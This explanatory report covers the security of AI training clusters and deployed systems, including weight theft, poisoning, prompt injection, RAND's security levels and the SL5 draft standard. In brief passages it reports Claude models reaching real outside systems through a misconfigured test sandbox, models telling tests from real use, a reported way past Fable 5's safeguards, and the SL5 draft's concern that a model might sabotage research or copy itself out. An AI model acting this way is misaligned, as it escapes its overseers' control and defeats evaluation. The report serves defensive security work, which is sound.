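# Securing the Training of Foundation Models and Assuring AI Systems in Operation

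## What training environments and deployed systems are, and what each can lose

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people adapt to many uses, from drafting letters to writing software. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, a very long list of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. The developer produces that file in a training environment, which consists of the machines, data, code and staff involved in building and testing a model before release. The public later uses the model as part of a deployed system, which is a model in use together with the software, data, tools and permissions around it.

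Few people need access to a training environment, so its owner can try to keep everyone else out. A deployed system has to accept input from strangers, and its operator needs some reason to believe that it will behave acceptably whatever they send. Theft and sabotage are the main worries during training, while ordinary mistakes and hostile input matter at least as much during use. The two settings overlap, though, and the easiest way to see where is to follow one model through its life.

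### From raw text to an insurer's assistant

Heron is a hypothetical model that a developer trains and an insurance company later deploys as an assistant for its claims staff. Its development and use follow the stages that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

Heron starts as text, which engineers collect from across the web using automated programs and may also buy from commercial suppliers. They and hired data workers remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and label examples. Because the programs copy public web pages, an outsider can get material into the training data by publishing a page, without breaking into anything. Attackers can use this opening for data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to make the finished model misbehave.

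In pretraining, the next stage, the network processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the chips, while others rent them from a provider whose engineers and technicians then also work close to the model. Staff run the cluster through a management plane, the systems that start, configure and update its machines, so an intruder who controls the management plane can control the cluster. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which the run can resume after a fault. A checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as good as the finished model, so a training environment usually holds several files worth stealing.

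Pretraining yields a base model with broad knowledge but unpolished behaviour. Engineers refine it by training it further on chosen examples, and then by reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. The reward may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as verifying a sum or running a program against its tests. These programs are best run in a sandbox, a confined computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from reaching anything else. If the developer wants Heron to work as an agent, a model that uses tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages, it will train Heron with those tools at this stage. Heron therefore acts on computers belonging to the developer or its suppliers well before any customer sees it.

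Outsiders help test models before launch. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined its own staff in attacking the safeguards of the model Fable 5 before launch, for thousands of hours in total. Governments may do more of this testing. An executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs US officials to design a voluntary scheme that would give federal agencies access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

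A model under test is unreleased, so its developer wants to guard it like any other research asset, but it is also running, sometimes with tools, on machines that someone else may have set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built all four test environments. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which is standard in such tests because testers want to know what a model can do without them.

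A developer can release a model by publishing the weights for anyone to download, or by keeping them and letting customers send requests over the internet. Heron's developer keeps the weights and copies them to servers for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. It also builds a product around the model. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between model and system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access.

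The insurer never receives the weights. Its programmers write standing instructions for the assistant, connect it to the claims files and company mail, and decide what it may do, for example letting it read a file but not approve a payment. From then on, the people who can influence Heron include the claims staff, the insurer's administrators and anyone who can send the insurer an email. The text of that email enters the model alongside the instructions, and current models do not reliably separate the two. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's interest. A competitor who is a paying customer can also collect Heron's answers in bulk and train a second model on them, giving that model some of the same abilities. This technique is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately on their own models.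 Meanwhile, Heron's developer gathers feedback, repairs faults and trains the model a little more, so Heron keeps returning to the training environment.

### Security and assurance

Security means protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability against someone who means harm. For Heron, this means keeping outsiders from copying the weights, altering them or taking the service offline. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a harm, such as an access rule or a log. Choosing controls requires a threat model, which is a statement of what is protected, from whom, and what that attacker can do. A control that stops an amateur may not stop an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organisation RAND (2024), is built around a scale of attacker capability that runs from SL1, protection against amateurs, to SL5, protection against the top operations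 of the most capable states.

Assurance is evidence that justifies confidence in a stated claim about a system, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Some definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, are narrower and concern only whether security controls work. Another covers correct functioning, protection against users' and programmers' unintentional errors, and resistance to deliberate intrusion. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* treats assurance more broadly, as measuring, evaluating and communicating an AI system's trustworthiness. The wider sense suits AI better because many of an assistant's failures involve no attacker.

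On this reading, an insurer can want assurance that Heron is secure, just as it can want assurance that Heron is accurate. But these are different claims, and one can be true while the other is false. Suppose that Heron's weights are very well protected and no intruder has ever come near them. A claims handler asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe in an empty house, and the assistant says yes when the policy excludes it. The system is secure but unreliable. Now suppose the assistant gets such questions right month after month, but a copy of its weights has been on a stranger's server since March. Copying the weights doesn't change the original, so customers would notice nothing and measured accuracy would stay the same.

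Reliability and security also require different evidence. To estimate reliability, the insurer can sample ordinary requests and count the failures, and it might accept one bad answer in a million. An attacker looks for a request that fails and then sends it as often as they like, so a low average failure rate is weak evidence of security. Security testers therefore search for failures. If they find none, they have shown only that those testers found none with the time and access they had. Anthropic made this kind of claim for Fable 5, saying that no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The company added that it suspected no model could currently be made perfectly resistant, and the US government soon came to believe that somebody had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

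Even tests of ordinary behaviour have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use, so a good result before release may not hold afterwards.

An assurance case can help keep such claims accurate. NIST defines it as an auditable document that sets out a claim, the argument for it, the evidence and the assumptions. For the insurer, the claim might be that the assistant will never show one customer's file to another. The evidence could include a review of the assistant's permissions, the results of attempted attacks and some months of logs. One assumption would be that the insurer's login system works. That system is not part of the model, and Heron's developer could not check it, so someone at the insurer would have to.

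NIST has built a similar division of labour into its guidance. It maintains a large general catalogue of security controls and is writing overlays for it, an overlay being a set of changes and additions that fits the catalogue to one kind of system. In NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, one planned overlay is for developers, and four more cover uses, among them assistants and agents. (The grand title dates from October 2026. A presidential order had told US agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence", and the project itself is the same one as before.)

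### What an attacker can take, and what the owner can get back

Set side by side, the two environments look like this. The last row leaves attackers out.

| | Training environment | Deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Weights and checkpoints, including those of unreleased models; training data and code; research methods; the soundness of the training run | Weights on the serving machines; users' data; the accounts and tools within the model's reach; correct behaviour |
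| Who would attack | States, competitors, criminals, disloyal or careless staff | Anyone with an account, or with a way to put text in front of the model; competitors after its abilities; states and criminals after the weights |
| How they get access | Stolen staff credentials, insiders, suppliers, the management plane, planted data | The normal input channel, documents and emails the model reads, a vendor's login, a break-in at the servers |
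| What a loss looks like | A copied file with the original intact; a wrecked or subtly altered model; leaked methods | Private data sent to an outsider; a harmful action by an agent; abilities copied through the service; an outage |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Theft: no. Sabotage: often, by returning to a clean checkpoint, if somebody notices and one exists | The fault: often, by a patch, narrower permissions or a shutdown. Data already gone and actions already taken: frequently not |
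| What goes wrong with no attacker | Failed chips, bugs in training code, badly labelled data | Wrong answers, misread requests, outages |

Theft of weights is the worst entry in the table because weights cost a great deal to produce but little to use. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars by 2026. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture, which is the plan of the model's network, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them anyway. The estimated cost of the computing power in 2024 was less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief could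 also run the model without the developer's filters, usage logs or terms of service.

The owner of a leaked model cannot recall it. RAND reported in 2024 that a leading model had already leaked beyond recovery at least once, and arguably twice, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Research methods are even harder to protect than a model file of several terabytes, which is too large to memorize. In a later study, RAND researchers observe that such insights exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

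A deployed system gives its owner more room to recover, because the owner can withdraw access and later restore it, which no developer can do with weights that strangers have already downloaded. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and it did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later rescinded the order after the company had added safeguards, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

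The shutdown was still incomplete. A week after the order, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the industrial security firm Dragos, still had a preview version of Mythos, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency had lost its access. To shut down a model completely, an operator first needs to know everywhere it is running.

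Stolen access falls somewhere between a stolen file and a faulty product. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat reportedly used that same preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 200 organisations because of its skill at finding software flaws. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they got in on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect beyond the vendor's environment. According to these reports, the group could use the model but never had its weights. Anthropic could end that use by closing an account, but the group kept whatever it had already learned from the model.

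The same holds for most failures in use. If a hidden instruction makes Heron send a claimant's medical records to an outsider, the insurer can, within the hour, remove the assistant's permission to send mail, but the outsider will still have the records.

### The same file in both places

The table lists weights in both columns, which makes it harder to treat the two environments separately. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains why both need them. Users' requests have to reach machines that hold the weights, so those machines must be connected to the outside world. Researchers building the next model also need weights on their machines. Attackers can target each location and the credentials that give access to it.

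Model weights are harder to secure than other valuable digital assets because they must be decrypted and loaded onto chips to be used. A popular product may use them thousands of times a second. OpenAI compared them with the master keys behind the internet's system of website certificates, which their owners can keep offline permanently and even split into pieces held by different people. Holders of cryptocurrency can do something similar with their savings.

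Training environments and deployed systems need different kinds of access, and a careful developer can exploit the difference. RAND points out that most uses of a model never require anyone to read the whole weight file. The machines that answer customers' questions can sit behind an interface that accepts a request and returns text, with no command for handing over the weights. Access is harder to restrict in research, where people copy, alter and compare models as part of their work. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes requiring more than one person's approval for access to stored weights, letting that access expire, and blocking outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. Practice elsewhere may be looser. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers'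 own hardware.

OpenAI hoped that better chips would eventually narrow the gap. With confidential computing, weights would stay encrypted until they reached a processor whose identity had been verified, so a thief who broke into the surrounding servers would find only encrypted data. In 2024 the company called the technology nascent. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed, and putting confidential computing into practice ranked fourth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but none has an obvious reason to misreport this work as unfinished.

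Until Heron is finished, its weights are about as safe as the least secure place that holds a copy. A developer could secure its training cluster heavily and still have the model stolen from a rented server on another continent. Unreleased models are a partial exception because the copies for serving customers do not exist yet. OpenAI prioritizes protecting unreleased weights over everything else in its research environment.

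Developers also use their own models internally before releasing them. If Heron's developers let it write code for the cluster that is training its successor, a deployed system is running inside the training environment and has permissions there. Gekker and colleagues treat agents that act against the systems hosting them as a separate security problem. Outsiders cannot easily judge how common such arrangements are or what limits developers set. Bengio and colleagues single out internal deployment as an area where the public and policymakers know especially little.

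## Training clusters and ordinary data centre standards

A company that wants to secure a data centre usually picks a published standard, works through the controls and often pays an auditor to check them, so that customers need not rely on the company's own claims. Heron's developer could do the same for the cluster that trains Heron. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, explains why this would leave some important things uncovered.

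The analysis covers only data centres that have one owner and one user and do nothing except train frontier models, the most capable of their time. It excludes the servers that answer customers' requests and the rented clusters on which many companies train. The Foundation compared this case with the standards that companies use most, including NIST's general catalogue of controls (SP 800-53), its controls for contractors who hold sensitive government information (SP 800-171), its Cybersecurity Framework and its AI Risk Management Framework. The Foundation also looked at the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audits that customers of cloud companies often ask for, and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

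Its main finding is that nobody designed these standards for AI training. They work in the settings they were written for, and many of their controls belong in a training cluster too. But an operator currently has to treat the cluster like any other data centre or improvise its own controls. Improvised controls may give good security, but they give poor assurance because outsiders have no agreed standard to assess them against.

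### Six gaps

In an ordinary data centre, security teams worry most about traffic that crosses the edge of the network, such as customers' requests and the web pages sent in reply. They can inspect it at a firewall, and can also divide the internal network into segments and guard the crossings. Training instead produces traffic among thousands of chips, which each process part of the data, work out how the weights should change, and combine their answers before going on. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes sudden bursts of this traffic over networks that let one machine read or write another's memory directly. These networks lack the usual places to inspect and block traffic, because a firewall in the middle would slow the run and segments would separate chips that have to work as one machine. According to a list of risks from the security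 firm Lava Labs, which appears in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, these internal networks also often lack encryption and good monitoring.

Defending the edge still helps against theft, because a thief has to get the stolen file out. Guo and Tomlinson mention that high-security sites can cap the rate at which data leaves. At 100 megabits per second, two terabytes would take almost two days to transfer, which gives defenders some time to notice. A cap doesn't help against sabotage, which doesn't require taking data out. The edge is also getting harder to define. Microsoft connects data centres in different places to train a single model, so internal traffic crosses long-distance links where it might be intercepted.

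The management plane is a problem because it gives broad control over the cluster's servers. A cluster has thousands of servers, too many to restart by hand, so each has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. The controller works independently of the operating system and can change how the server starts and install new firmware, the software built into a device. An intruder who controls it is operating below the level at which most security software runs. Ordinary servers have these controllers too, but the Foundation warns that in a training cluster, a break-in through the management plane can spread from machine to machine.

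Operators also have to trust their hardware suppliers to provide secure firmware. AI chips, network cards and switches all have their own firmware, and malicious code in it can survive reinstalling the operating system or even replacing the disk. A large buyer would normally demand evidence that the firmware is secure and buy elsewhere if it got none, but only a few companies sell this hardware, so the buyer has little leverage. Guo and Tomlinson think intense demand has made the problem worse by shortening development cycles. IAPS's policy study *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that governments map the components that come from China and move those supply chains to more trusted locations.

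Frequent checkpoints help a training run recover from hardware failures but make the model harder to protect. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run that has lasted for weeks. The operator therefore wants frequent checkpoints that the recovery software can reach quickly. But each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and the model is easier to keep secret when there are few copies and few people can get to them. The Foundation finds that existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoint systems or the integrity of what they hold. Integrity matters because a run that resumes from an altered checkpoint carries the alteration forward, so Heron's own engineers could install a sabotaged version of their model while believing that they were repairing a fault.

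Monitoring tools that work in an office network may be unable to keep up with the volume of data in a cluster. They would also have to distinguish an intruder's activity from many innocent faults. Guo and Tomlinson describe defective chips that pass the manufacturer's tests and then silently produce wrong arithmetic, so a strange result during training is weak evidence of an attack. Even when an alarm is reliable, deciding whether to stop a cluster is harder than deciding whether to unplug a suspicious office laptop, because stopping a cluster is expensive. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, put the cloud price of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, at three to four dollars an hour. At three dollars, stopping 50,000 of them for a day to search for an intruder would waste $3.6 million.

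Electronic equipment also gives off signals while it works, and somebody nearby with the right instruments may be able to learn what it is processing. Governments shield rooms against these emanations when the work inside is classified, but data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against them or against attacks on power and cooling. Most companies can reasonably ignore emanations, but a developer whose threat model includes a capable state can't. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is for such developers, and it bases its physical requirements on US rules for rooms that hold classified information.

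### Measures for the meantime

The Foundation recommends that operators start with the high-impact set of controls in the standard catalogue, SP 800-53, which is meant for systems whose failure would do severe harm. They should record where the internal and management networks need something different. They should also list weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and protect checkpoint storage as strictly as a system that can control others. The management plane belongs in "Tier 0", the class for systems that can take over everything else, which means isolating its network, hardening the routes to the management controllers, monitoring them where possible and vetting firmware suppliers.

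Operators also need agreed names for incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, and a plan for each. The Foundation tells them to allow for intruders who stay unnoticed for a long time and for slow recoveries. A competent security team could do most of this now. Vetting suppliers looks like the weakest measure because buyers have little leverage, and none of the measures restores the missing inspection points inside the cluster.

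These measures are meant to serve until there is a dedicated standard, and several bodies have begun work on one. In a July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson also find that AI data centres lack established standards. They reached this conclusion differently, starting from NIST's guidance for scientific supercomputers, which also have fast internal networks. Their analysis covers serving models to customers as well as training, but leaves buildings, power and cooling to a separate effort. The agenda for a NIST workshop held the same month (NIST, 2026) includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a NIST framework for AI data centre security standards.

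ETSI, a European standards body, has gone further in one respect by specifying that a platform should support recovery of training after a failure or cyberattack, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for data centres that run finished models, the half of the problem that the Foundation set aside. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed security specifications for training among the work to be done. They added that these must not slow researchers down, which may be the hardest requirement to meet.

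### OpenAI's research supercomputers in 2024

One developer, OpenAI, has published enough of its design to compare with the six gaps. In June 2024, it described how it protected the clusters on which it trained its models. That description is now out of date, because OpenAI tightened the security of its research environments after an incident in July 2026. Another important difference is that OpenAI was a tenant on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, whereas the Foundation assumes that the developer owns its infrastructure.

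Researchers at OpenAI logged in through Microsoft's identity service, which checked for unusual logins and could require further checks when a session seemed risky. To open the storage that held model weights, they requested access through an internal service called AccessManager, which required the approvals and expiry dates already described. GPT-4 suggested a narrow role that would give the access needed, so that people didn't request a broad one for convenience, and a human reviewed the suggestion.

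The researcher's program then ran under Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many machines, with rules that limited its privileges and network access. Some riskier tasks ran behind an additional layer of isolation. OpenAI used private connections to destinations outside the cluster where it could, which kept the list of permitted internet addresses short. Engineers needed approval from more than one person before deploying code that changed the cluster itself. An automated process restored the expected configuration, usually several times a day, so an unauthorised change might not have lasted long. OpenAI allowed exceptions when research required them, with other controls to compensate.

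| Gap | What OpenAI described | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal traffic | Limits on each program's network access; extra isolation for some tasks | Inspection of traffic between chips |
| Management plane | Narrow roles in Kubernetes; joint approval of changes; automatic resets | Management controllers and their network |
| Firmware and suppliers | Nothing specific | How it or Microsoft checked the hardware |
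| Checkpoints | Joint approval, expiring access and private connections for stored weights | Checks that nobody had altered a file; any separate rule for checkpoints |
| Detection and response | Several kinds of monitoring, with details withheld; mock attacks by staff and outside testers | Whether monitoring kept pace; when OpenAI would stop a run |
| Emanations and buildings | Nothing specific | Physical protection of the site |

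The design is strongest at controlling who may do what, which is also a strength of cloud security in general. Most of the omissions concern hardware and buildings, which were largely Microsoft's responsibility, so the table does not prove that anyone neglected them. OpenAI plainly knew about these gaps. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists six measures OpenAI had called for a month earlier, including trusted computing on AI chips and better data centre security. OpenAI also wrote that protecting weights was a bespoke problem, and that it was evaluating existing standards together with custom controls. The Foundation recommended a similar approach twenty months later.

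Amazon has relied on its existing cloud in much the same way. In its safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, Amazon promises isolated networks for training clusters and encryption for stored checkpoints, with the keys held in a certified service. The encryption would protect the checkpoints if someone stole a disk, but not if someone used the account of an employee who is allowed to open them.

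### The case for ordinary cloud security

Nearly everything OpenAI described would also suit a bank, and some security writers conclude that a training cluster is mostly an ordinary cloud with expensive chips. *Chapter 7 — Infrastructure*, part of an online book on AI security, argues this at length under the subtitle "AI Is Just Cloud at Scale". On this view, a training pipeline resembles the pipelines companies already use to build and release software, and a store of models is like a store of any other program files. A server with AI chips needs the same updates and restricted accounts as a server without them.

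The chapter attributes many failures to the label "AI", because it leads companies to exempt these systems from their normal reviews. Data scientists then give training jobs broad permissions because that is quicker than tracing a permission error. Companies also put the whole system on one undivided network and delay updates because chip time is expensive. If this is right, a special standard for AI could do harm by leading a company's experienced security staff to think the cluster is not their responsibility.

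Some evidence supports this view. The cloud security firm Wiz, whose findings appear in ITPro's *Wiz*, traced 80% of cloud breaches in 2025 to basic mistakes such as exposed passwords and bad configuration. It found that AI had multiplied the places where old weaknesses appear but had not created new classes of weakness. However, Wiz counted breaches of cloud systems in general, and very few of those systems are frontier training clusters.

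David Schwed, an executive at an AI infrastructure company, replies in CyberScoop's *AI security’s ‘Great Wall’ problem* that cloud security is necessary but insufficient. He argues that attackers will bypass a well-defended server through suppliers, AI agents with broad permissions, or employees they can trick or coerce. This is a fair warning about AI systems as a whole, but it gives the Foundation's case little support because cloud security teams already worry about suppliers and staff. Lava Labs addresses the question more directly. It considers the risks of AI data centres largely similar to those of traditional ones, but finds that AI changes how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how far the damage spreads.

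### ShadowRay

Two public reports on real attacks provide a test of the objection. Ray is open-source software, maintained by the company Anyscale, that spreads AI work, including training, across many machines. By default, Ray ran jobs for anyone who could reach it over the network. Anyscale considered this a feature, since its documentation told users to run Ray only inside a network they had secured themselves. Many users left it open to the internet anyway.

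In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters, some for at least seven months. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected. The most visible loss was computing power, which the attackers used to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power at stake might be worth almost a billion dollars, which is the value of the equipment rather than the victims' losses.

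Oligo also found evidence that attackers had copied password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that a thief may be able to crack. The machines exposed database logins, private keys and access tokens for services including OpenAI, Stripe and Slack. SecurityWeek reported all of these as stolen except the Slack tokens, which it described only as exposed. Oligo was more careful about most of them, describing only what an attacker could do with them.

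In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz, researchers at Oligo, reported a second campaign by different attackers. The number of Ray servers exposed to the internet had grown from a few thousand to more than 230,000, though some were decoys and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. The attackers again took computing power, including from a cluster of more than a thousand machines that would cost over $3 million a year to rent. They also took the login details for a company's production database. One compromised server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, but the researchers do not establish that anyone copied them. Neither report confirms the theft of a particular model or the sabotage of a training run.

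These attacks mostly support the objection. A login requirement or a properly configured firewall would have kept the attackers out, and SP 800-53 has long contained controls of both kinds. None of the victims needed shielding against radio signals. But one opening could expose a cluster of a thousand machines, which is the kind of reach that worries the Foundation. Ordinary precautions could also fail. Because Anyscale disputed that Ray had a vulnerability, many scanning tools ignored it, so a company that scanned its systems and installed every update could still have been exposed.

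The reports are also a poor guide to what a state might do. Oligo could find these clusters because they were open to the internet, and cryptocurrency miners leave traces in a machine's workload and network traffic. An intelligence service that copied one checkpoint from a private cluster would probably leave nothing for an outside researcher to find. The affected organisations that Oligo described in 2024 included medical companies, video analytics companies and elite educational institutions, which are very different from the single-owner frontier facilities that the Foundation had in mind. ShadowRay therefore supports the objection about how most AI clusters fail, but it is weak evidence about the few that a state would most want to enter.

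Heron's developer can accept both arguments, since the Foundation itself tells operators to begin with the ordinary catalogue. A service exposed to the internet deserves attention before radio emissions do. Ray's users now have a simple way to protect theirs. An entry in GitLab's database of security advisories recommends turning on token authentication, which makes Ray check for a secret credential before it accepts a job. According to the same entry, the vendor plans to make this the default in a future release.

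## RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft standard

A login requirement would have stopped the attackers who took over Ray clusters, but it would not stop an intelligence service that has bribed an employee who knows the password. RAND's 2024 study of model weights includes a scale that helps developers decide which of these attackers to plan for, and outsiders now use it to rate the leading laboratories. RAND thought at the time that nobody could yet reach the top level, SL5. In March 2026 a group of security specialists published the first draft of a standard for reaching SL5.

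### Ways to reach the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and searched for evidence of past attacks. They listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker might get closer to stealing a model's weights. The great majority had already worked against real systems. RAND included the others because experts considered them likely or because several experts knew of unpublicized cases. The study leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection, which someone stealing weights is less likely to need.

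Four of RAND's nine categories of attack cover familiar computer crime: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, perhaps through a forgotten, less secure copy of the data. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as picking up signals that equipment gives off), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

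An attack on a model's weights may begin on a system that doesn't hold them. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, the attackers started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had existed for more than two years. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Spending on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so Heron's developer could have excellent network security and still lose the model through careless hiring.

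The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. RAND used the scores to assign defences to security levels. A defence against a given vector belongs in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to organised criminals and insiders but higher for states, so a company concerned only about criminals can ignore them.

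The scores are rounded averages of opinion, and opinions varied most about states and methods outside ordinary computer security. RAND suspects the scores are too low. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on public cases will miss some of what states can do.

### Five attackers and five levels

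RAND's five classes describe operations rather than organisations, because the same state can put far more effort into one target than another. An operation in one class can do everything that operations in lower classes can. Each security level is the protection a system needs to stop operations in the class with the same number.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
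| SL1 | Amateur attempts, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Ordinary cloud security, multifactor login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort | The same basics applied everywhere; weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access; interfaces that make weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
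| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, except for production use; protection equivalent to that for top secret information; eight independent layers |

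RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. RAND did not believe that the products and practices available in 2024 could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It expected SL5 to require new technology and probably help from national security agencies.

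The step from SL2 to SL3 may be the awkward one for a growing company, because its threat model then includes its own staff for the first time. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought more restrictive interfaces would make the number matter less.

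Experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, SL5 would impose a heavy burden for little protection. Most of the evidence that could settle this disagreement is secret. RAND also describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so rating a company takes judgment, and two competent assessors could differ.

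### Methods are harder to confine than weights

A thief with enough chips and engineers could use the methods behind Heron in every later model they train, while Heron's weights would give them only Heron. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND scale to these methods, which include model designs, training techniques and ways to run a finished model more cheaply. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival with two years' worth of stolen methods could match an older model with an eighth of the computing power.

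Some of the most valuable methods take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in the researchers' workshop believed that even the idea behind the transformer, the design most language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Attackers therefore have reason to target the places where people talk. According to an online essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology.

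Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. The experts thought that human intelligence (getting secrets from people) and other routes outside computing were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know the whole of an important method. The first two of the five levels for protecting methods require little beyond good industry practice. The third adds formal classification of data and a programme to detect disloyal staff. Above the third level, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication.

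Such rules would interfere with the conversations researchers use to improve each other's ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for methods than for weights, because a company can secure a file without changing how most of its staff work. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. The separation would be imperfect, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

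### The attacker in the SL5 draft

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit body founded in March 2025. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data centre providers. The standard's acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though it states that they do not necessarily endorse its contents. Version 0.1 is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

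The task force assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. It is thinking mainly of attacks on a laboratory close to automating AI research entirely, whose best model would be worth more for research inside the company than for sales to customers. Other states would have strong reasons to steal such a model, or to stop the laboratory from having it.

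The draft also treats the model as a possible insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself outside the facility. Many defences against spies would also help against such a model, and the task force has left measures specific to this threat for later versions.

### The network and its weight enclaves

A laboratory at SL5 would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The network could reach several sites, including offices in a city, if each met the same physical rules. It would contain weight enclaves, which are closed areas for the models the laboratory has decided need this protection. All work that requires direct access to the weights, from training to studying the model's inner workings, would happen in an enclave.

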